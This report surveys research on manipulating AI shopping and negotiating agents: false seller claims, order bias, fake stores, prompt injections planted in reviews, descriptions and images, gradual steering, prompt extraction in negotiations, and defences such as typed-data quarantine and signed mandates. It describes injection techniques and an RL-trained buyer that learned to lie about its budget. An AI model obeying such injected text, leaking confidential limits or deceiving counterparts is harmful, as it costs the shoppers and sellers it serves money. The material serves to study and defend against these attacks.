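Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested agents in something closer to a real market. The team, mostly from Microsoft, simulated restaurants and building contractors, with 33 customers and 99 businesses in the smaller version and 100 customers and 300 businesses in the larger. An agent for each customer searched for businesses, questioned their agents, received offers and paid for one. The researchers scored each purchase as

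utility = value × fit − price

An agent's score is fit times value, minus the price paid. Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, an agent that buys it for $18 with the requested outdoor seating scores $40 − $18 = $22. Without the seating, the agent scores −$18.

When search returned the three best-matching businesses, agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total.

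The researchers then compared honest business descriptions with five manipulated versions. These contained invented awards and certificates, invented reviews and customer numbers, false warnings about food poisoning at competitors, or one of two prompt injections. The basic injection was disguised as a system instruction to always choose that business, and the strong one as an emergency alert that competitors were closed or under investigation.

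| Model | Effect of the manipulative descriptions |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none from any version |
| GPT-4.1 | Little |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little, except from the strong injection in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Injections often captured all payments, and ordinary persuasion also worked |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B | As for GPT-4o, with invented awards and reviews especially effective |
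| Qwen3-14B | Unclear, because it rarely managed to pay anyone |

Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation here, while the slightly newer Sonnet 4.6 would pay 8% more for a product with a "#1" claim, probably because the tests differed. The simulated restaurants used capital letters to make claims about food poisoning and 50,000 satisfied customers, which a good model can recognise as suspect. Buecheler and colleagues used one plausible sentence, and nothing else distinguished the products. A model that ignores crude manipulation may still use a modest claim to break a tie, and a marketplace is less likely to remove a modest claim.

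### First in the list and first to answer

Listing order mattered less than seller claims for price-sensitive models. With two identical products and no claims, being listed first was worth 1.0% on GPT-4o, 1.2% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.2% on Llama 3.3 70B. It was worth 14% on GPT-4o mini and more than 80% on Nova Micro. Llama 3.1 8B, the seventh model in the main audit, chose the first product in about 97% of trials, so the researchers left it out of their comparisons.

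The bias toward the first product was far stronger when Buecheler and colleagues showed a model screenshots instead of text, which matters for agents that shop by looking at web pages. At equal prices, the model chose the first product every time. With a 30% price difference, it still did so in 78% of trials. The more expensive product came first in half of the trials, so the model must have chosen it at least 56% of the time when it came first.

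In the simulated market, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose about equally among three identical businesses, regardless of their order in the search results. Qwen3-4B preferred the last one listed, choosing it 57% of the time among restaurants and 67% among contractors, so a seller who paid for the top place would have wasted the money on that model.

The order in which offers arrived had a much larger effect. Agents accepted the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, but the advantage was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1, which accepted the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer in some conditions, although false claims had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5.

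Taking the first offer is a mistake only if some offers are better than others. Agents also did worse when they had more businesses to choose from. When the search returned 100 results instead of three, total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact unsuitable businesses and then accept their early offers. If so, a seller with a poor product can profit by replying quickly, and has less reason to improve the product.

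### More recent tests

Two tests from autumn 2026 suggest that agents still miss good deals and accept bad ones. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight models in a simulated shop called Tool-Lab. The agents were less likely to find the lowest unit price when their instructions were vague and looking up product details carried an artificial cost, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*. If a 500 g bag of coffee costs $8 and a 750 g bag costs $11, the larger bag is cheaper per gram, but an agent that sees only the prices may buy the smaller one. A seller could exploit this without lying by putting the weight three clicks away from the search page. Shoppers can help prevent this by asking for the lowest price per gram instead of "good value".

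Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, tested nine models in 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. They bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs, and only Claude Opus never did. If each model had the same number of runs, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average, and Opus avoided it in all 684 of its runs, so its true rate for that deal is probably below half a percent. This is a practitioner's test for a search-marketing publication, and a model's response to one obvious fake is weak evidence of how it would handle subtler ones. The results are still evidence against the idea that agents in general no longer have this problem.

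### Ratings and pages written for AI

The MIT Media Lab ran more than 80,000 experiments with 17 agents on a realistic shopping site, varying prices, ratings and persuasive messages. Buecheler and colleagues describe the resulting shifts in choice as large and predictable, which gives sellers a reason to fake ratings. AI has made fake reviews cheaper to produce and more convincing, according to the public broadcaster TPT, and old giveaways such as strange grammar are disappearing. Amazon and Google use AI to detect fake reviews.

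Comparison data is unreliable even when nobody is trying to deceive. Product.ai, a startup that sells checks of product claims, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity the same 220 shopping questions five times each. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports that 86% of the questions produced a repeatable factual conflict, for instance over a price or a specification. Product.ai had a commercial interest in finding many conflicts. But if the services often disagree anyway, a seller's false figure will not stand out.

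Agents also draw on pages outside the shop, and companies now design such pages so that AI systems will cite or recommend them, a practice called *generative engine optimisation*. Much of this is harmless, such as stating a kettle's noise level in plain text. Buecheler and colleagues judge whether the practice is acceptable by whether the claims are true, though they add that a claim can be plausible without having been verified.

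False pages seem to work best where little else exists on the subject. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that researchers posted about a made-up concept on websites that AI search tools cite. Four tools repeated it within a week, while posts on other topics mostly failed. A popular phone has thousands of pages about it, so one more hardly matters, but a new brand may have only a handful. Thinly traded tokens are easier to manipulate for a similar reason.

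A competitor can use the same weakness to damage a brand. Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a test in which a fake investigative article about an invented company contradicted the company's official answers. Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode all treated the article as true. In an experiment by the marketing agency Fractl, AI models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of runs, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). Both firms work in marketing and chose companies with no real history, which is the easiest case for manipulation.

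Fractl also found that about half the recommended brands changed when researchers asked the same question twice. Even so, in tests by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and a partner, an agent's pick matched at least one other agent's 73% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026). More specific requests changed some of the choices. A seller can therefore learn which products agents tend to favour for a broad request and imitate their pages.

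### Fake stores

A fake store makes false claims and may never deliver. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reports that scammers use AI to copy real stores and that shopping agents often can't tell the difference. Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) reports that the data company Spokeo had found 65 such stores imitating 60 brands by mid-November 2026. Perplexity recommended us-stussy.com as the official site of the clothing brand Stussy, whose real address is stussy.com.

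The monitoring firm Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. These sites included copies of real stores, revived versions of dead ones and sellers of knockoffs. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it. Focal News gives a figure of more than 18% for Podqi's research. That is higher than the rate Landymore reports for any chatbot, so it probably covers more kinds of site, including invalid addresses.

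Smaller brands and brands that had gone out of business as independent shops were the most exposed. People still trust a closed store's name, but no owner is left to dispute a copy. Android Authority reports that copies of the store of one such brand, the British shoe seller Russell & Bromley, reached ChatGPT's shopping results, and that researchers suspect scammers deliberately planted pages for AI systems to find.

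The security company F-Secure asked ChatGPT about a sweater from a suspicious advertisement. ChatGPT repeated the seller's claims that the sweater was on sale for $59.99, down from $199, and that only six were left. It also mentioned some bad reviews, which were evidence of a scam, and advised paying by credit card. Hackread's *AI Browsers Can Be Tricked Into Paying Fake Stores in PromptFix Attack* reports that an AI browser tested by Guardio Labs paid a fake store despite a suspicious web address.

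Most of this evidence concerns recommendations. The losses are poorly documented, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of the total. A reporter for Tom's Guide lost $150 on a swimsuit after following an AI's suggestion. A person who checks the web address before paying can still stop the scam, but an agent with a stored card removes that check.

### Defences

The most direct remedy is for marketplaces to supply verified data. A marketplace knows how many units each seller has sold, so it could show that number for every product and delete the seller's own version. It could also give every return rate in the same form, which would remove the 22.3% premium for "9 out of 10 buyers keep it". Fact-checking alone would not remove that premium, because both ways of stating the rate are true. But most of the agent orders that Forter counted went through stores' ordinary web pages, where no marketplace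 checks anything. An agent can still refuse to pay a store whose address isn't on a list of verified merchants. That would have caught the Stussy copy, but it would also exclude honest new shops until somebody verified them.

Random ordering takes less work, and the buyer's software can do it without help from the platform, which has no reason to offer it if it sells the top places. The software can show the model the same products twice, in opposite orders, and choose the cheaper pick if the answers differ. With GPT-4o this would save little, since being listed first was worth only about $1.30 on a $130 item. With a model like Llama 3.1 8B the answers would almost always differ, so price would determine nearly every choice. Shuffling has no effect on false claims, however, and it discards any useful information in the original ranking.

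Comparing several offers would remove most of the advantage of answering first. The agent could wait a minute, then choose among the offers that have arrived. If offers for the same item are spread evenly between $90 and $110, the first one costs $100 on average, the best of three costs $95 and the best of ten about $92. Most of the saving comes from the first few offers, so the agent can keep its list short, which helps because the simulated agents did worse with long lists. Ordinary code can compare total prices and unit prices more reliably than a language model can. An obvious response for a seller is to send three offers under three names, so the agent has to check that the offers come from different businesses.

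After a purchase, a shopper can return the product or request a chargeback, in which a bank takes a card payment back from the seller. These remedies are the best protection against a store that delivers nothing, provided the shopper paid by card and notices in time. They are much weaker against exaggeration. Suppose a false claim about headphones earns a seller an extra $17 on each of 100 orders, and each return costs the seller $40 plus the extra $17. About 30 customers would have to send back working headphones before the lie became unprofitable.

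## Instructions hidden in what a shopping agent reads

A seller who adds "best-selling" to a listing must still convince the agent that the product suits the shopper. In prompt injection, the seller, or anyone else who can post a review, writes instructions in the text the agent reads, hoping the agent will follow them.

### Why a language model may obey a product page

A shopping agent's software joins the shopper's request to whatever the agent has just read, such as a product page and its reviews, and gives the language model the result as one long string of text. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, write the model's answer as F(p || d), where p is the request, d is the outside text and || means joining the two. Developers can put labels around d, but the model still has to determine from the words which sentences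 to act on. Its training rewarded it for following instructions in text, so it sometimes follows instructions that a stranger wrote.

A conventional repricer lacks this weakness because it turns a rival's price into a number before doing anything else. If the price field contains "19.99", the program undercuts it by a cent. If it contains a sentence, the conversion fails and the program skips that rival. An attacker can still feed the program a misleading number, as with the decoy toy at $12.01, but no number can make it price below its floor.

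### A claim or an order

A false claim gives the agent wrong information but doesn't change its goal. If a listing falsely describes a kettle as the quietest on the market, an agent looking for a quiet kettle may pick the wrong one, but a reliable noise measurement would correct the mistake. An injected instruction gives the agent a new goal, such as adding a particular kettle to the cart, and better data may then make no difference. Jacob and colleagues make much the same distinction. They count any input that makes the model depart from its task as an injection, but exclude attempts to mislead it with false information.

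The sentence "buyers on a budget should choose this" can be read as a claim that the product is good value or as an instruction to an agent with a thrifty user. Suppose it appears on a $45 kettle listed beside an equally good one at $30, and the shopper has asked for the cheaper. An agent that treats the sentence as a claim compares the prices, finds the claim false and buys the $30 kettle. If an agent has read both prices and still buys the $45 kettle, it has probably treated the sentence as an instruction. Such wording is hard for a marketplace to ban because it can be ordinary advertising to one model and an injection to another.

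Hidden text can also give an agent false information without changing its task. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports 3,000 trials with text planted in industrial documents. The attacks succeeded in 65.1% of all trials and 62.8% of those on procurement. Text meant to falsify a value worked in 74% to 97% of trials, depending on the task, while text meant to override the task worked in 36% to 58%.

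### Who loses in a simulated shop

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, built a benchmark called StakeBench around a working copy of an online shop. Their attacker could change only reviews, the ratings attached to them and the product data that sellers supply, all of which ordinary participants can change. The team tried 13 attacks three times each in 12 product categories, on two browser agents (NanoBrowser and BrowserUse) with two models.

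The attacks succeeded in 42% of runs on NanoBrowser with GPT-5 and 69% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On BrowserUse, the rates were 53% and 54%. Since switching models made a large difference on NanoBrowser but almost none on BrowserUse, a model's security score is a poor guide to the safety of a product built on it.

Attacks on the shopper, such as inducing a purchase or extracting an address, succeeded about half the time but disrupted the shopping task in only about 19% of runs. Many victims would have received a plausible product and noticed nothing. Attacks on other sellers, such as cancelling orders or distorting ratings, succeeded in 57% to 60% of runs and disrupted the task about twice as often. Nearly all of these attacks also harmed the marketplace, for example by imitating its official notices.

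Attacks worked best when the attacker's product was in the category the shopper wanted, which also made them hard to notice. Agents bought the product in 71% to 79% of those runs, compared with 28% to 31% when it was in another category. In a separate test on BrowserUse, the attack succeeded in 71% of runs that began at the shop's homepage and 97% of those that began at the hidden text. The difference seems to come from agents that got lost on the way to the text, so an agent that navigates better may be more vulnerable.

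Wang and colleagues also paired a hostile review with a rating that contradicted it. This cut the attack's success rate from 56% to 19% with GPT-5 and made no difference with Gemini. The mismatch is little use as a defence, because the attacker writes the review and sets the rating, and so can make them agree.

The rates come from attacks that the researchers picked from a larger pool after trial runs on other models. Both tested models are older ones, from 2025, and others may do better, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the simulated Magentic Marketplace.

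### Steering an agent in small steps

An attacker can also manipulate a shopping agent without giving it a recognisable order. In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack they call objective drifting. A shopper tells the agent to favour low prices. Over as many as 15 steps, the product descriptions and search results it reads then suggest that something else, such as the brand, matters more. Each passage looks harmless, but together they can lead the agent to choose a more expensive product. Another language model writes the passages and revises them based on how the agent responds.

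The table shows how often this succeeded, in percent, with no defence and with each of two simple defences. One defence repeats the shopper's request at every step. The other uses a small classifier to look for malicious instructions in what the agent reads.

| Model | No defence | Request repeated | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 92.2 | 69.0 | 25.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 51.7 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.7 | 31.0 | 7.8 |
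| Llama-3.1 | 67.4 | 37.9 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8 | 10.3 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.3 |

In a different set of tasks, GPT-5.1 obeyed a single blunt injected order only 2% of the time, yet gradual steering worked on it in 74% of cases. A developer who tested only blunt orders would have thought it safe. Gradual steering requires control over much of what the agent reads before it buys. A seller with dozens of listings might have that control, but someone who posts one review would not.

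### Pictures that outweigh the price

Many agents look at screenshots, so a seller can attack them through the product photo. In a small test, Wang and colleagues added false promotional claims, visible to a human shopper, to the picture of a 15-pack of Diet Pepsi. The claims raised its share of the agent's choices from 10% to 77%. A low rating beside the picture reduced that share to 23%.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) describes PriceBlind, a method that alters a product photo in ways a person would be unlikely to notice. It changes each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. An optimisation program chooses the changes so that the model's internal representation of an expensive item moves closer to that of cheap goods. The altered photo contains no claim or instruction that anyone could read.

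The researchers tested 200 pairs of products, one cheap and one expensive. For each pair, the shopper had either set a clear price limit or asked for the cheapest option. When the attackers had full access to the model, two phone-based agents shown altered photos chose the expensive item in 82% and 79% of cases, compared with 4% when the photos were unaltered. In some successful attacks, the agent mentioned the high price and then called the product a basic option.

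The rates were 41% for GPT-4o, 39% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 35% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all models whose workings the attackers could not see. Those models are now old, and the test had them pick a point on a single screenshot. The attackers also knew the page layout, which a seller uploading a photo might not know.

Separately checking the price before purchase cut the attack's success rate against the first agent from 82% to 12%, and to 9% when combined with a more robust image model. But the check also reduced correct choices on unaltered pages from 96% to 88%. If all failures are equally harmful, the check is worthwhile only when more than about one in ten shopping tasks involves an altered photo. The case for the check is stronger if most of the new failures are refusals to buy, which harm a shopper less than paying for the wrong item.

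### What a signed payment proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) tries to make purchases by agents trustworthy through *mandates*, which are digitally signed records of what the shopper has authorised. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines AP2 and three other protocols. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the version of AP2 released in April 2026 works.

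If the shopper is present, the shop signs the final cart. The software then computes a *hash* of the cart, a short code that changes if anyone alters it. The shopper sees the details on a screen that no language model controls and approves two mandates containing the hash, one for the shop and one for the payment companies. If the shop later changes the price from $130 to $150, the hashes no longer match and the payment fails.

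A shopper who won't be present for the purchase signs limits in advance, such as headphones for up to $150 from any of three named shops. The agent later signs the purchase with its own key, and the shop and the payment companies check the purchase against the limits.

These signatures prove that the shopper authorised the purchase, or at least the limits around it, but not that the agent's choice was free of manipulation. Suppose the best pair of headphones costs $110 and a hidden instruction leads the agent to a similar pair at $149. Every check succeeds, and the shopper overpays by $39. A tight limit still helps because it restricts how much the shopper can lose, just as a cap on loans protects a lender whose price source an attacker can distort.

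In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) demonstrated the problem on an earlier version of AP2. They built a shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it ten times for outdoor basketball shoes. An instruction hidden in one product's description put that product first every time. In ten trials without the instruction, no irrelevant product came first. The mandates remained valid throughout, even though the ranking clearly contradicted the shopper's request in six of the ten attacks.

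The attack succeeded in all ten trials, but that result is consistent with a true success rate of only 75%. The experiment covered one request and one model, and the shopper still had to approve the cart. However, the attack required only control of a product description, which every seller has.

Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they built their own. They listed 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk, including corrupting what an agent reads before anyone signs. According to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), AP2's records can show what information each party received, which may help in a dispute. The records don't help a shopper whose agent has bought something the shopper didn't approve.

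### Separating the reader from the buyer

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the rule that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any consequential action. One way to apply this rule is to fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. A shopping agent might commit to searching, choosing one product and paying once. A hidden instruction then can't make it email the shopper's address to someone, because the plan has no such step. But a dishonest seller might still win the sale with a hidden instruction, because it can influence which product the agent chooses.

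A stricter design uses two models. A quarantined model reads the page but has no tools, and a privileged model can click and pay but never sees the untrusted text. Jacob and colleagues let the quarantined model send only *typed data*, meaning numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. In their shopping agent, the quarantined model scores each review from 0 to 10, in whole numbers, on how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged model receives the median of each score across the reviews. An instruction hidden in a review can at worst produce a wrong number, so the buyer gets much the same protection as a repricer.

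A test of the defence used GPT-4o on 500 shopping tasks. In 31.7% of cases, an injection in a review made the undefended agent reject a product it would otherwise have chosen. The defence reduced this to zero. The defended agent fully met the shopper's request in 22.4% of tasks, compared with 21.8% for the undefended one.

That comparison probably understates how much less useful typed data makes an agent. The test scored purchases by their features and price, and the researchers had added the reviews themselves, so reducing the reviews to numbers could hardly lower the score. In a second experiment, an agent had to fix software bugs that people had described in prose. Typed data also cut successful attacks from 98.9% to zero in that experiment, but the share of bugs fixed fell from 68.3% to 45.0%. Similarly, a shopping agent limited to typed data couldn't learn from reviews whether a tent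 leaks at the seams unless the designer had included a field for leaks.

The shopping agent quarantined the reviews, but its privileged model still read the rest of the page, including the seller's description, where Debi and colleagues put their instruction. Closing this gap would mean reducing descriptions to typed fields as well, such as weight, colour and capacity.

Typed data can still be false. If five honest reviews score a product at 8 and a competitor adds six fake ones that score it at 0, the median falls to 0. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this risk in their design for a product recommender, which processes each review separately so that it can affect only the product it reviews. A malicious review can still give that product top marks in every category, but so could an ordinary fake review.

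### Asking the shopper to confirm

The simplest defence is for the agent to ask the shopper before paying. This should catch a blender that nobody asked for. It is much weaker against an overpriced kettle when the shopper wanted a kettle, because even an alert shopper sees only the product in the cart and may never learn about the cheaper ones the agent passed over. The agents tested in StakeBench fell for that kind of substitution most often. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

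Asking the user to confirm each purchase also removes part of the reason for having an agent. A reasonable compromise is to ask only above a set price, and to show the cheapest close alternative next to the agent's choice. Ordinary code would have to find that alternative, since a corrupted agent could pick a poor one.

### Attackers who keep trying

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. They tested seven models on 1,024 tasks, first with the original text and then with an attacker that could rewrite it after each failure, for up to 64 attempts in total. The table gives the attacks' success rates, in percent, against five of the models. The last two columns split the rewritten attacks into those meant to change the agent's answer and those meant to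 make it alter something, such as a file or a message.

| Model | Original text | Rewritten text | Changes the answer | Changes something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 78.8 | 86.0 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 83.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95.4 | 97.0 | 91.4 |

The first column does not reliably predict the second. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 both look almost immune to the original text, but an attacker who keeps trying succeeds against one about two-thirds of the time and against the other nearly always. The column on answers may matter most for shopping, because a seller who wants to change a recommendation only needs to change the agent's answer.

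An attacker can run such trials privately on the same agent and publish only the version that works. If each attempt costs 50 cents, 64 attempts cost $32, which a seller who gains $17 an order recovers in two sales. Because the search stops at the first success, some of the texts it finds may have worked by luck and would fail on the next shopper.

Chen and colleagues also tested models as detectors of injected instructions. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general-purpose models, wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. A small detector they trained for the task wrongly flagged 1.4% to 7.4%, depending on the page format. If one page in 1,000 contains an injection, even the 1.4% rate would produce about 14 false alarms for each real attack.

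A model can follow an injection even if it is able to recognise it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page when asked to look for attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages. This is far above its 2.1% in the table, probably because this test counted any sign of compliance, while the one in the table counted only attacks that achieved their full goal.

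The study has no adaptive results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, the newest models among its detectors. Some newer models have been more resistant than their predecessors, but the results for Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 are a good reason not to rely on the model alone.

### Are there real losses?

People do plant injections on live websites. Chen and colleagues' collection includes more than 32,000 pages built around these injections, and attempts to override a user's preferences were common enough to get their own category. The collection doesn't show that shoppers have lost money as a result.

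The other public evidence is mainly demonstrations and warnings. *Письмо в ящике, хаос в браузере* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Zenity Labs showed at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 that instructions hidden in an email could take over a browser agent that was only sorting the inbox. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports that a group of global banks warned a month later that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security.

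No one seems to have documented the total that shoppers have lost to injected instructions, and agents still place few orders. But few shoppers would notice a small overpayment, so the lack of reported losses is only weak evidence that such losses are rare.

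## Exploiting language models that negotiate or set prices

A negotiating agent can lose money without obeying any hidden instruction. Most of what the other side writes is meant to change what the agent will accept, so the agent can't simply ignore it.

### The bargaining range

Suppose a seller's agent may not sell a bicycle for less than $60, and a buyer's agent may not pay more than $100. These are their reservation prices. Any price in between leaves both sides better off than no deal, so the bargaining range is $40 wide. If B is the buyer's limit, C the seller's limit and P the agreed price, then

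buyer's share of the range = (B − P) / (B − C)

If a seller would accept $60 and a buyer would pay up to $100, a price of $80 gives the buyer half of the $40 range. A buyer who learns the seller's minimum can offer $62, refuse to go higher and take 95% of the range.

Some models make offers outside their permitted price range. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested models as buyers with a private budget. Llama 3.3 70B offered more than its budget in about 16% of negotiations, while GPT-5.4 with high reasoning never did. Ordinary code can prevent this by blocking any offer over the budget. An attack that moves the price within the permitted range is harder to stop, because every result looks like a legitimate deal.

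### Asking for the limit

In February 2025 MIT held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that then negotiated with one another. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) analyses about 120,000 of these negotiations, over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The version published in 2026 covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

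An agent called Inject+Voss claimed the most value for itself. It sent its counterpart what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from an opening offer to a best and final one. In the same message, it promised that the answers "will not be visible to me". If the bicycle seller's agent answered $110, $85 and $62, Inject+Voss would know almost exactly how low it could push the price. It then answered every worse proposal with "How am I supposed to do that?", a line from the negotiation author Chris Voss.

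In *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, Pungas describes ways to learn a negotiating agent's limit without injecting a command. He told agents that he had lost the paper with their offers and asked for a reminder, which often produced a figure close to the limit. He also proposed steadily worse terms while adding absurd extras, such as bags of chips or wedding invitations, to keep the conversation going. Telling an agent that it had already offered a better price did not work.

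A trader who probes a market maker's program pays a little for each test trade, but these questions cost nothing. Walsh points out in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that people would probably recognise such a request as improper.

Inject+Voss did not win the competition overall, because the ranking also counted the other side's satisfaction, on which it finished in the bottom 4%. That would not deter a one-time buyer. The overall winner, NegoMate, worked out its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before each negotiation, and had safeguards against revealing this analysis. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for the other side's satisfaction. The results don't separate the effect of the planning from that of the safeguards.

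GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models may be less likely to reveal confidential information. Still, the safest way to protect a reservation price is to leave it out of the model's input.

### Anchoring

In *anchoring*, a very low or very high first offer pulls the final price towards it, which can happen even if the offer gives no information about the item's value. Liu, Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to see whether a buyer's agent would discover this effect. They started with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and its reward was the share of the bargaining range it won. It received no reward for a failed negotiation, and they deducted a full point for an offer above the budget.

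In one test, the buyer had $56 to spend on a beauty product with a list price of $70. The untrained model opened at $50, received a counteroffer of $60 and immediately offered its full $56. The trained model opened at $10, raised its offer to $25 and then $30, and bought the product at that price. It falsely told the seller that it could go no higher. The reward depended only on the price and on following the rules, so the model learned to bluff without being told to. Market-making programs can learn to spoof in a similar way.

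The model took time to learn how far to push sellers. Its opening offers fell steeply in the first 12 rounds of training, and over the next eight, sellers walked away more and more often. The model then opened a little higher. From about round 30 it lowered its opening offers again but argued for longer, and it still reached a deal about 90% of the time.

The table gives average scores on 128 products not used in training, each tested four times. A score of 1 means the buyer took the whole range in every negotiation.

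| Buyer | Neutral seller | Begging seller | Insulting seller | Unyielding seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3 30B | 0.766 | 0.695 | 0.499 | 0.117 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 0.380 | 0.126 | −0.001 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.342 | 0.290 | 0.067 | −0.069 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, thinking | 0.324 | 0.283 | 0.073 | −0.019 |
| Untrained Qwen3 30B | 0.013 | −0.017 | −0.158 | −0.369 |

The trained model did almost twice as well as GPT-5.4 against the neutral seller. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained model scored 0.408, compared with 0.182 for GPT-5.4 as the buyer, even though it had been trained only against Qwen3. It reached a deal less often, 75% of the time compared with 91%, but more than made up for this by gaining more from each deal.

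These sellers could not sell below cost, because the researchers' software intercepted any attempt. The experiment therefore measured how far a skilled buyer can move the price within the range. It did not test whether the same buyer could persuade an unprotected seller to sell at a loss.

### Begging, insults and planned anger

The begging seller pleaded for a higher price. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute the other models' low scores against it to "artificial empathy", but those models also scored poorly against the neutral seller. Begging lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 0.022, or about 5%, and Kimi's and DeepSeek's by 13% to 15%. Insults and threats lowered GPT-5.4's score by more than two-thirds. On the $40 range, its average gain would fall from about $16 to $15 with the begging seller and to $5 with the insulting one. The most effective tactic was refusing nearly every offer.

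Hostility did less well in the MIT competition. Counterparts often walked away from an agent instructed to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Agents with warm instructions reached more deals, though they got less from each one. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when the other side has poor alternatives and so has to stay. Insults may therefore lose fewer sales for a seller of scarce goods than for a seller of common ones.

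An attacker can also plan an agent's emotions in advance. In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a buyer's agent express one of seven emotions, such as anger, sadness or happiness, in each turn. They started with random sequences of emotions, kept those that led to quick deals at low prices, and combined and altered them to produce the next set. The agents bargained over 20 items from Craigslist, worth between $50 and $5,000.

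Sellers running on GPT-5-mini tended to concede to buyers who expressed anger or disgust, while those running on DeepSeek V3.1 tended to concede to sadness or fear. Sellers running on Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly reacted to a buyer who expressed the same negative emotion throughout, but the evolved sequences of emotions worked on them too. In one set of runs, the buyer's savings rose from 11.4% after one round of evolution to 41.7% after five, and negotiations became shorter.

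The dollar value of those savings is unclear because the paper defines them in two ways: as the discount from the asking price, and as a share of the gap between that price and the seller's cost. For an item priced at $1,000 that cost the seller $700, savings of 41.7% would be $417 under the first definition and $125 under the second.

### Invented rival offers

Long and colleagues also found sellers' agents inventing deadlines and making false claims about demand. Buyers can similarly invent a rival offer. Suppose the bicycle seller asks $80 and the buyer claims another shop charges $70. If that is true, the buyer won't pay more than $70, so the range shrinks to $10. A seller who believes the claim might accept $69.

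If a product costs the seller $60, accepting $69 earns $9. Holding out for $80 earns $20 if the buyer is bluffing about a rival's offer and nothing if the offer is real, so holding out earns more on average when fewer than 55% of such claims are true. A human shopkeeper learns from experience how often they are true, but a model that starts each conversation afresh has no such record unless the shop supplies one, and its training may incline it to give customers the benefit of the doubt. The shop can also ask for a link to the rival's offer and have ordinary code check the price and stock.

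### Trying again on another copy

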